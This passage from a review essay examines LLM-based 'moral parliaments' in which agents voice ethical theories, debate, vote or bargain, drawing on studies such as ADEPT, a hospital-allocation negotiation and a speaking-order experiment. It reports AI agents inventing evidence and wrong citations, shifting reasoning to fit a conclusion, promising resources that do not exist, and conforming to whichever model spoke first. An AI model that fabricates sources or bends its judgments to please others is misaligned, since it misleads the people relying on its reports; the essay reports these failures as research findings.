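The full design trains the generators and modifiers with reinforcement learning. A generator's reward depends only on its own evaluator's score for its answer. A modifier has to defend its theory and also write something the other delegates can accept, so its training rewards three things: a high score from its own delegate's evaluator, a high credence-weighted total from all the evaluators, and a win, meaning its revision has the highest total in that round.

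A modifier that maximized only the total score could become what Ouwerx and colleagues call a "people pleaser". For instance, a deontological modifier might endorse killing one person to save five because the utilitarian and virtue evaluators would score that answer highly. To discourage this, the modifier gets a substantial bonus for winning only if its own evaluator scores its answer above a set threshold.

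As an illustration, suppose deontology has a credence of 0.2 and its modifier is choosing between two revisions. The first gets 0.3 from the deontology evaluator and 0.9 from each of the others, for a weighted total of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. The second gets 0.7 from the deontology evaluator and 0.75 from each of the others, for a total of 0.74. Without a threshold, the first is more likely to win the round and receive the bonus. With a threshold of 0.5, the first would receive almost no bonus even if it won, while the second would receive the full bonus if it had the highest total.

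The threshold only withholds the bonus, though. The first revision still earns more for its total score, so whether the modifier learns to avoid that revision depends on how the three rewards are weighted. If the threshold is high, a theory with strict prohibitions may score every realistic compromise below it, which would leave that theory's modifier with no incentive to win.

The designer also has to decide how a modifier may change the text. Ouwerx and colleagues recommend allowing any change, but they recognise that a modifier could delete the whole answer and start again. If every modifier did that, each finished answer would be only the view of the delegate who revised it last. They also consider letting modifiers only add text at the end. This prevents deletion, but no added text can reconcile "pull the lever" with a ban on killing. The modifier might add a sentence calling the previous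 answer immoral and recommending the opposite, and the parliament's answer would then contradict itself.

None of this has been tested. Ouwerx and colleagues never built the generators or the modifiers, and they end the island example before any evaluator has scored it. Their one experiment covered only the evaluators, and it belongs with the comparisons to a single model.

The final choice is also less parliamentary than the revisions. Following Newberry and Ord, they say in their introduction that the delegates believe decisions are made by proportional chances voting, but their procedure contains no vote, and the modifiers learn to aim for the highest total. In effect, the parliament maximises expected choiceworthiness. Its scores, like AMULED's ratings, don't show how much is at stake. A deontological evaluator could give 0 to both an answer that recommends a small lie and one that recommends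 a murder.

The circle changes the options the evaluators choose from. They choose among the revised answers rather than the first ones, so an uncompromising first answer can win only if every modifier leaves it unchanged. This helps when the revisions are good, but if they are bad, the parliament still has to pick one of them, even if an original answer would have had a higher total.

### Six personas and 32 ventilators

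In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built and ran ADEPT, a debate among language models, and gave them a fixed list of options. Every participant was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, instructed to play a different persona. The instructions set out each persona's guiding principle, typical questions, decision criteria, debating style and forbidden arguments. Some personas represented ethical theories, and others represented people with a stake in the decision, such as nurses.

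In the scenario, an English health region expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours but has only 32. The panel has to recommend one of four policies.

- Dynamic prognosis gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term. A committee reassesses them every 48 hours and may move a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse to someone else.
- The worker boost follows the same procedure but adds a point to the scores of essential workers.
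- One-shot allocation uses the first prognosis score only, and nobody may take a ventilator away in order to give it to another patient.
- The tie-break lottery also ranks patients by prognosis. If several tie for the last ventilator, there is a draw, in which people from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.

The six personas made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot. ADEPT recorded every speech, vote and reason. Zohny then ran the debate again with a deontologist and a legal adviser in place of the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist.

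| Persona | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Absent |
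| Deontologist | Absent | One-shot allocation |
| Legal adviser | Absent | Tie-break lottery |

The tie-break lottery won by four votes to two both times, but with different supporters. Only the disability-rights advocate backed it on both panels. The other three personas that took part in both debates changed their votes. (The paper's abstract says that four did.)

The two panels also gave different reasons. On the first, the Catholic bioethicist objected that moving a ventilator makes one patient's death a means of helping another, and the care ethicist worried about families who would dread the next reassessment. On the second, the legal adviser argued that moving a ventilator could breach the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The deontologist agreed that nobody should move a ventilator but also rejected the lottery, arguing that the extra tickets deny patients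 equal respect.

The consequentialist's switch is the hardest to defend. In the first debate, it claimed that dynamic prognosis would save six to nine more people, and that this gain outweighed the psychological harm to staff by about six to one. In the second, it gave more weight to lost public trust, lawsuits and staff who leave. It now favored the lottery, which it estimated would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%. No data supported either calculation, and Zohny describes the revised one as "adaptively convenient". A utilitarian may count lawsuits and public trust, but they were just as relevant in the first debate.

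The unchanged result is not very surprising, because the tie-break lottery and one-shot allocation hardly differ. Both rank patients by their first score, so they pick the same people unless there is a tie for the last ventilator. The lottery policy doesn't mention withdrawing ventilators, but the personas took it to rule out reassigning them. On that reading, the most serious moral question was whether a hospital may take a ventilator from one patient to save another. The first panel split four to two on this question, and the second unanimously opposed taking the ventilator.

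The new members may not have caused the change. Zohny ran each panel only once, with o3 set to vary its output somewhat from run to run. If the nurse would switch to the lottery in half of all debates on the first panel, we can't infer from her vote on the second that the legal adviser influenced her. Zohny writes in *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post summarising the work, that the nurse switched once the legal adviser had explained the consequences. But the reasons quoted from her ballot concern the bond between staff and patients. Zohny also replaced two members at once, so even a reliable difference between the panels wouldn't show which of them mattered. Repeating each panel twenty times, and adding panels with only one replacement, would separate these possibilities.

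Repetition alone wouldn't explain why the lottery won twice. As Zohny points out, o3 may favour solutions that look fair and uncontroversial, whatever its instructions. Six copies of o3 would then agree for a reason unrelated to the theories. Running the same panels on other models would help test this, as would a vote before the opening statements, since ADEPT's ballot records only the personas' final positions.

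The personas showed some of the creativity that a moral parliament needs. The disability-rights advocate proposed adjusted prognosis scores and a lottery for more than the last ventilator. The nurse drafted a mixed protocol in which each patient would keep a ventilator for a five-to-seven-day trial before any reassessment. Neither could put these ideas to a vote, because the four policies were fixed. The personas also invented evidence. The care ethicist cited two studies to support claims about moral distress and public confidence, and both citations were wrong.

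ADEPT is closer to a hospital ethics committee than to a moral parliament. Each member gets one vote, regardless of how much credence their theory has, and several members don't represent a theory.

### Two agents and eight patients

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave the agents more room to compromise. Instead of voting, two agents negotiated over how to divide a hospital's resources among eight patients. The standard version had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots and limited amounts of two medicines and of nursing time. Over three rounds, each agent proposed a complete allocation, explained it and criticised the other's.

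One agent received an ethical framework through retrieval. A program searched philosophical texts for the five passages most relevant to the current exchange and added them to the agent's prompt. The utilitarian agent, for example, drew on Mill's *Utilitarianism*, and the care ethics agent drew on Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice*. The other frameworks were egalitarianism, which aims to reduce inequality; prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off; libertarianism; and John Rawls's theory of justice, which here requires the allocation that is best for the worst-off patient.

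The second agent either had no framework or was prompted to favour patients who were white, young, male, wealthy and so on, regardless of medical need. Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent. They used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two openly available models from 2024.

The table gives the average score of the worst-served patient in each agent's final allocation, for the five frameworks with reported results. A patient's score is the number of needed resources they receive in any amount, divided by the number they need.

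| Framework of the first agent | First agent, facing a plain opponent | Plain opponent | First agent, facing a biased opponent | Biased opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

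The agents apparently influenced each other. Under every framework, the first agent did less for the worst-served patient when it faced a biased opponent than when it faced a plain one. The biased agent's own score ranged from 0.061 to 0.503, although its instructions to discriminate stayed the same. Oddly, it scored worst against the Rawlsian, whose theory gives priority to the worst-served patient. Without a score for the biased agent on its own, we can't tell whether the Rawlsian made it more extreme or failed to influence it.

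The retrieved texts didn't reliably make an agent better at pursuing its own theory's goal. On the Rawlsian measure, the Rawlsian agent came fourth out of five against a plain opponent. On expected survival, the utilitarian agent scored 5.17 and the prioritarian agent scored 5.54. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards prioritarianism regardless of the retrieved texts.

The scoring and the searches may also be to blame. A patient who needs a medicine counts as served after receiving any amount of it, so an agent can score well on several measures at once by giving everyone a little of everything. In a debate that Chaki and colleagues print in full, the utilitarian agent searched Mill using terms such as "maximin", which comes from Rawls, and "relational care", which comes from care ethics. These searches probably missed the most utilitarian pages.

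Their main claim is that the two agents jointly reach a fairer allocation than either would have reached alone. The reported results don't establish this. They include separate scores for each agent's final allocation but no score for a joint one. They also lack first-round averages, which would show whether the debate improved anything. The significance tests compare one agent with the other, so they don't test the main claim.

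Chaki and colleagues chose the debate they printed partly because it went wrong. The two agents soon agreed on who should get the beds, the ventilator and the operations, but then both kept adding medicine for one patient without taking it from another. By the last round, one had allocated 50 units and the other 53, although the hospital had only 45. The worst-served patient's score in the utilitarian agent's allocation fell from 0.50 to 0.25.

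Chaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a perfectly fair agreement to Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, no rule for combining several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a poor explanation because the experiment had no rule for combining rankings. The theorem also doesn't explain why two agents would promise more medicine than they have.

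### The order of speaking

Much better evidence on how discussion affects moral verdicts comes from agents with no assigned theory. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". They picked the posts that human commenters disagreed about most. The models could blame the person who posted, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

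The study compared two forms of debate. In the parallel form, the models answered at the same time, and if they disagreed, each read the other's answer before the next round. In the sequential form, they took turns, so the second model read the first one's answer before giving its own. Both forms ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas when it debated Claude and 0.6% when it debated Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. From these results alone, GPT-4.1 would seem to have firm moral opinions.

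But in sequential debates, GPT-4.1 readily followed other models. In the parallel form, where neither model could see the other's first answer, GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas. In the sequential form, they agreed on nearly 90% when Claude spoke first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 apparently moved towards a verdict it had already seen, while Claude, if anything, moved away from one.

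Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated the two tendencies with a statistical model that controlled for the dilemma and each language model's usual preferences. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were about eight times higher if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and about nine times higher if another model had just given it in the same round. When another model had just given a verdict, Gemini's odds of giving the same one were about five times higher, while Claude's barely changed.

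The order could also shift the overall verdicts. GPT-4.1 absolves the poster more often than the other two models. When all three debated in turn, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with the poster absolved. When Claude went second, the effect disappeared.

Different instructions only partly changed these habits. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that consensus mattered as much as the correct verdict, all of them revised more often, but they didn't agree more often. When told to convince the opponent, the models revised less and agreed much less. GPT-4.1 remained less flexible than the others in the parallel form even when consensus was a goal. Frequent revision did not reliably lead to agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, changed its verdict in up to 45% of dilemmas but ended without agreement more often than any other model in the study.

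The averages come from more than 30,000 debates, so they are far more reliable than anything from ADEPT, although each experiment ran only once and newer models have replaced the three main ones. An assigned theory might make a model steadier, and how far debate makes an agent depart from its theory needs separate testing. But if delegates behave this way, the first speaker gains influence unrelated to its credence. For example, a Kantian delegate built on Claude might persuade a utilitarian one built on GPT-4.1 in one speaking order but not the other, even with the same arguments and number of seats.

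Neither the Automated Parliament nor ADEPT rules this out. The Automated Parliament's circle fixes the order in which delegates revise each answer. ADEPT's secret ballot stops the personas from copying one another's votes, but they have already read everyone's speeches by the time they vote. A designer could collect a private verdict from each delegate before the debate, then run the debate several times with the speakers in random order. If the decision changes with the order, the parliament hasn't settled the question, even if the delegates are unanimous in a single run.

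### Putting the theory in the judge

A designer can also assign the ethical theory to the judge instead of the debaters. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), the debaters differ in what they accept as knowledge. For instance, an empiricist debates a supernaturalist. A separate adjudicator agent holds the ethical theory. It makes no arguments and has no access to the debaters' assigned worldviews.

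In each round, the debaters challenge one another's claims and answer the challenges. For every exchange, the adjudicator gives each side one score for logic and one for ethics, both between 0 and 1, under whichever systems of logic and ethics the user has selected. It combines them as follows:

side's score = (logic weight × logic score) + (ethics weight × ethics score)

The two weights add up to 1. If one side leads by at least a set margin, it wins the exchange. Otherwise, the exchange stays unresolved. Each debater keeps a structured list of its claims and how strongly it holds them. A debater that loses an exchange to a challenger must weaken part of its list, which also weakens any claims that depend on that part.

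Suppose a challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7, and a verdict requires a margin of 0.1. For the same arguments, the challenger wins 0.8 to 0.5 if only logic counts, the defender wins 0.7 to 0.3 if only ethics counts, and equal weights give the challenger 0.55 and the defender 0.60, which is too close for a verdict.

Giovannelli and Kent observed such a reversal when they had an empiricist and a supernaturalist debate whether free will exists. They used OpenAI's o4-mini in every role and ran ten five-round debates under each scoring setting. The empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator scored only logic or logic together with deontology, but the supernaturalist came out ahead when it scored only deontology, although the arguments were similar.

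A practical advantage of this arrangement over a debate between theories is that the adjudicator never has to reach agreement with anyone, so its theory isn't exposed to several rounds of persuasion. The user can also replace deontology with utilitarianism without changing the debaters, which makes it easier to trace a different verdict to the change of theory.

However, the experiment didn't make that replacement. It compared deontology with logic, so it doesn't show that two ethical theories would favour different sides. Free will is also a strange topic to use, because whether it exists is not a question about what anyone ought to do. An adjudicator that scores only ethics may prefer the supernaturalist because belief in free will sounds more compatible with duty and responsibility, but that isn't evidence that free will exists. Giovannelli and Kent also tried two more ethical questions,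 about rights for AI and genetically modifying future generations, but they ran only one debate on each.

Using a single adjudicator with a single ethical theory poses a larger difficulty for anyone who is morally uncertain, because it resembles My Favourite Theory with a debate beforehand to improve the arguments. To represent several theories, the designer would need an adjudicator for each, much like the evaluators in the Automated Parliament. When those adjudicators disagreed about who had won, the designer would again need a rule for aggregating their verdicts.

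## Bargaining between theories and whether agents do it

Delegates bargain when each gives way on an issue it cares less about to get its way on one it cares about more. Unlike debate, bargaining doesn't require anyone to change their mind. For example, a deontologist who lets the utilitarians allocate a charity budget in exchange for their support for a ban on lying may still think the utilitarians are wasting the money. Neither voting nor averaging opinions lets a delegate give up influence over one decision to gain influence over another.

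### When a trade is worth making

Suppose a decision-maker has credence 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2, and the theories disagree about two issues. The numbers are each delegation's gain from winning an issue, measured on its own theory's scale.

| | Seats | Gain from winning issue A | Gain from winning issue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 60 | 1 | 9 |
| Theory 2 | 40 | 9 | 1 |

Under majority rule, theory 1's delegates win both issues, so they get 10 points and theory 2's delegates get none. Theory 1's delegates have no reason to trade, because they would lose at least a point by making any concession.

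If both delegations expect proportional chances voting, theory 1's delegates have a 60% chance of winning each issue, so they expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6 points. Theory 2's delegates expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. But if theory 1's delegates concede A in return for B, each side is certain to get 9 points. With these stakes, both sides gain from the trade whenever the credence in theory 1 is between 0.1 and 0.9.

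In Newberry and Ord's procedure, the delegates falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, so theory 1's delegates settle for 9 points when they could have had 10. Any delegate that worked out the real rule would refuse the deal. A designer could avoid relying on a false belief by holding a real lottery, but only when the delegates fail to agree.

The delegates also have to keep their promises. If the parliament votes on A first, theory 2's delegates get their 9 points and would then do better by breaking the deal and contesting B. A single vote on the whole package removes that incentive.

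### The Nash bargaining solution

When several deals would benefit everyone, the delegates need a way to choose among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics. (It is not the same thing as a Nash equilibrium, although both come from the mathematician John Nash.) It relies on a disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if they strike no bargain. For two theories, the rule is to choose the option x with the highest value of

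(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂

Here u is an option's choiceworthiness under a theory, d is the theory's value at the disagreement point, and p is the credence in the theory. An option is eligible only if every theory does at least as well as at the disagreement point. In the example above, with the lottery as the disagreement point, the trade scores 3^0.6 × 5^0.4, or about 3.7. Giving both issues to one side isn't eligible, because the other side would do better in the lottery.

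The formula solves two of the older problems with moral uncertainty. Multiplying all of theory 2's values by 1,000 raises every option's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the formula needs no exchange rate between theories. Splitting a theory into two identical versions with half the credence each also leaves the ranking unchanged, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

When credences are equal and the total gain is fixed, the product is also larger if the gains are more even. A deal that gives each side 5 points beats one that gives them 2 and 8, since 25 is more than 16. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor who divides his credence between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, he will usually have to give everything to one cause. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each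 theory and the benefits increase linearly with spending, the Nash solution is to split the money in proportion to his credences, as many donors would like to do.

But a lottery for the whole budget scores just as high under the formula if each cause's chance of winning equals its credence. The lottery and the split then have the same expected value under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to flip a coin, and count this against the approach.

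The same feature weakens the argument that a parliament can reach compromises that expected choiceworthiness never selects. Suppose a compromise is worth 5 to each of two theories, and each theory's favourite option is worth 10 to it and 1 to the other theory. A coin flip between the favourites is worth 5.5 to each theory, so if the delegates may agree on a lottery, the Nash solution never picks the compromise either.

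### What happens if the delegates don't agree

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate what it would cost them. Ethical theories have no such fallback, so someone has to invent one, and the choice can greatly change the outcome. Suppose two theories divide a budget of 100, each values only its own share, and theory 1 has 0.6 of the credence. If both get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution weighted by credence gives theory 1 a share of 60. That share falls to 42 if theory 2 would get 30 without a deal and theory 1 would still get nothing.

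Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks without settling on one. The simplest gives each theory the worst outcome it could get from the available options. They test it on a grant-maker who is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do. The table gives their values for four applications, along with the Nash products for equal credences. (The exponents don't affect the ranking when credences are equal, so the products leave them out.)

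| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count | Product without the rat experiments | Product with the rat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 | Absent | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but including them as an option lowers the all-species theory's fallback from 10 to −50, which changes the winner from disease eradication to cash. Variance voting has a similar weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative when identifying the worst outcome, which excludes the rat experiments.

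If bargaining fails, another option is a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the credence in it. The fallback could also be an outside standard, such as doing nothing, but that would favour theories that judge inaction leniently. In a hospital emergency, a deontologist who sees no wrong in standing aside could wait for a better offer, while a utilitarian who counts every preventable death would accept almost any deal.

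An unfavourable fallback can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose theory 1 has 99% of the credence and prefers X to Y, while theory 2 has 1% and prefers Y. Suppose also that, for theory 1, disagreement is worse than Y by 200 times the gap between X and Y, and that theory 2 gets no more from X than from disagreement. The Nash solution then picks Y, because theory 1's delegates would lose so much from disagreement that their 99 seats don't help them.

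Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, base the fallback on ownership, an idea that Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had proposed earlier. Each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in its theory, and without a deal it spends that share as it likes. Credence therefore determines what each side brings to the negotiation, and the exponents are equal. (Combining their fallback with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents would count credence twice.)

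In one of their examples, a donor is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Without a deal, half her money would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both representatives regard malaria nets as the second-best use of the money. Let f, c and m be the fractions spent on fertility treatment, contraception and nets. The split is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism. Both values are 0 without a deal and 3 if all the money goes to nets, so the representatives agree to buy nets.

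Choices that can't be divided are harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative lottery tickets in proportion to credence and letting them make deals before the draw. In their flooded mine, 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, a coin flip between the shafts is worth 15 and 7.5 to the two theories. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives prefer it. (The paper lists 16 and 8, which doesn't match its description of the case but leads to the same deal.)

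No such deal exists if a decision-maker has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley and 90% in one that forbids it. The tickets then give a 10% chance that the decision-maker pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three offer an alternative in which the decision-maker takes the action most likely to win the draw, which here means not pushing the man.

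Ownership is a natural fallback for charitable donations, but it assumes that each theory deserves a proportional share. It can also reward threats. If a minority theory's representative would spend its share on something the other representatives find appalling, they may concede a lot to prevent it.

### Decisions taken one at a time

Voting on issues separately causes a different problem. Suppose three theories each hold a third of the seats. Theory 1 ranks A above B above C, theory 2 ranks B above C above A, and theory 3 ranks C above A above B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The parliament's choices are intransitive, so the order of the votes can determine the result.

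Newberry and Ord warn that a parliament working this way may make a series of decisions that is worse, by every theory's standards, than another available series. For example, three motions might each give two theories 1 point and take 5 from the third, with a different theory losing each time. Each motion passes by two votes to one, so every theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 points. Rejecting all three would have left them all at 0.

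Bundling the decisions helps, because delegates who saw all three motions together would agree to reject them. But Newberry and Ord point out that the problem disappears completely only if the parliament makes a whole lifetime of decisions at once, which is far too complicated to do. Even ten yes-or-no issues produce 1,024 possible packages, and thirty produce more than a billion. Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as nearly inevitable if the parliament is to avoid fanaticism.

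The Nash solution also depends on how one bundles decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

| Combination | Value under utilitarianism | Value under commonsense morality |
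|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, the Nash solution is the combination worth 9 to each theory. If she considers them separately, the solution is to flip a coin for each, which gives her a 25% chance of the combination worth −9 to each theory.

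Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any bundle smaller than a whole life is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily hold four combinations in mind, so she should consider them together. This answer is sensible for people but gives less guidance to a software designer, who can make the bundle almost any size.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. But in the published 2024 version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

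### Whether people prefer the sum or the product

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute appeal to intuitions about single cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead generated thousands of cases by computer and asked people about those in which one proposal has the largest sum and another has the largest Nash product. Participants saw three proposals from a local health department, affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one case, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has a larger sum than the second (203 to 153) but a smaller product (10,201 to 132,651).

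People clearly preferred the product. Each of the survey's four versions had 102 US participants and 216 responses to cases where the sum and the product favoured different proposals. When charts illustrated the proposals, 67% to 76% of these responses matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum, even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see. Without charts, 54% matched the product and 17% matched the sum, but many participants may not have followed the numbers. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts picked it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

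A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, it did no better than chance in the main set of cases unless the prompt described how to calculate the product. Its answers therefore don't show that it was weighing gains as either rule requires.

The study supports the product as a compromise between groups of people. It is less clear whether the result carries over to ethical theories, because a theory, unlike a group of people, isn't harmed when a proposal gives it almost nothing. The groups were also the same size, so the study doesn't show what people think when one side has 90% of the weight. In some applications, the sum and the product seldom give different results. They did so in 89 of the 12,600 cases that Moore and colleagues took from Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars.

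### What delegates need in order to bargain

To bargain, the delegates in a machine parliament need several issues to decide at once, or new options they can design together. Each delegate also has to know how much the issues matter relative to one another under its own theory. A designer could test this by offering the delegate gambles. In the two-issue example, theory 2's delegate should be indifferent between a certain win on B and a one-in-nine chance of winning A. If a delegate's choices between such gambles contradict one another, it has made up the numbers it gives for its stakes. Some theories don't assign such numbers at all. For example, a deontologist with an absolute ban on killing would not accept any gamble that involved breaking it.

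Delegates must be able to refuse a deal, and they need a credible fallback if they do. Refusal matters most when the other side has nothing to offer. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a demanding utilitarian who wants a commonsense representative to spend the money for a new car on malaria nets instead. Commonsense morality permits the gift but doesn't require it, so the representative gains nothing by agreeing, though a language model trained to be helpful might agree anyway.

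None of the systems built or designed so far meets all these conditions.

| System | Several issues in one deal | Relative stakes | What happens without a deal | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | No deals, but one vote budget covers many decisions | Partly, through how sub-agents spend votes | The votes decide | No deals to refuse |
| AMULED | No | No | The formula decides | None |
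| Automated Parliament (never built) | No | No | The highest-scoring answer wins | Low scores only |
| ADEPT | No | No | The vote decides | A vote against |
| Two-agent hospital debate | Yes: beds, operations, medicines and nursing time | No | Undefined | Yes, but with no set consequence |

The hospital debate of Chaki and colleagues comes closest to bargaining, because an agent could give up a bed for one patient in return for medicine for another. But the agents could avoid giving anything up by promising medicine that the hospital didn't have.

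Bargaining also takes time and resources. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should simulate negotiations between the people affected only when the benefit justifies the resources used, and otherwise rely on less demanding methods such as fixed rules. They propose subtracting a measure of the resources each method uses from its expected Nash product, then choosing the method with the highest result. This would help a parliament decide when to bargain, but the subtraction makes the scale of each theory's values matter again. Multiplying one theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change which deal wins, but it makes any negotiation look worth the resources.

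### A model trained to reach agreement

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about negotiation over values. It describes training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from 2025, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself over 1,100 dilemmas written by another model. The two copies played opposing personas from a set of 25 pairs, such as one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises, and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5 on "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training made it more likely to produce dialogue like that in the negotiations with above-average scores among the eight.

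During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained and original models' final answers to 100 new dilemmas. It chose the trained model's way of resolving the conflict in 63% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent. With less random text generation, the figure was 57%, and it varied by roughly 10 points between runs.

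These results show that training can make a model agree faster and write resolutions that another model prefers, but not that it bargains. Each negotiation concerned a single dilemma, and nobody measured how well the final plan served either persona's aims. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. To save memory, they showed each agent only the last two rounds, so a favour could drop out of view before the other agent returned it.

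In one of their examples, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona argues for confidentiality and the other for justice for the prisoner. The trained model's solution is to guide the client towards a voluntary confession. Both personas can accept this because neither has to give anything up. If the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

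The scoring also discouraged refusal, because a persona that rejected a bad deal earned 0 while one that gave in could earn up to 5. Even before training, the personas agreed about nine times out of ten, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence of bargaining skill. A better test would give the delegates known stakes on several issues and include cases in which no deal benefits both sides. In the two-issue example, a delegate that bargains for theory 1 should accept the trade when it expects a lottery and reject it when it expects majority rule, whereas a merely agreeable delegate would accept both times.

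## How faithfully an agent holds its assigned theory

Fidelity is how closely an agent's verdicts and reasons follow its assigned theory, and how stable they are from one occasion to the next. A delegate can bargain well and still represent the wrong theory. If the utilitarian and Kantian delegates in a machine parliament both argue for whatever the underlying language model would have recommended without instructions, their seats no longer reflect anyone's credence in utilitarianism or Kantianism.

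### Lying to save a life

Suppose a killer asks you where your friend is hiding, and a builder has told an agent to judge the case by a strict Kantian theory. The theory forbids you to lie, whatever good the lie might do, but allows you to say nothing. Kant himself held that lying would be wrong in this case. We can check whether the agent reaches the theory's verdict, gives the theory's reasons, answers consistently when the case is reworded, and keeps to the theory when someone argues against it. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another.

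| Agent's behaviour | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out the lie because the killer would probably see through it | The verdict | The reason, which would allow a lie that was likely to work |
| Allows the lie because the killer is treating your friend as a mere object | A Kantian reason for condemning the killer | The verdict |
| Rules out "lying to the killer" but allows "sending him to the wrong house to protect your friend" | The verdict under the first wording | Consistency |
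| Rules out the lie under every wording, then allows it when a utilitarian objects that your friend may die | Everything until the objection | Holding its ground |

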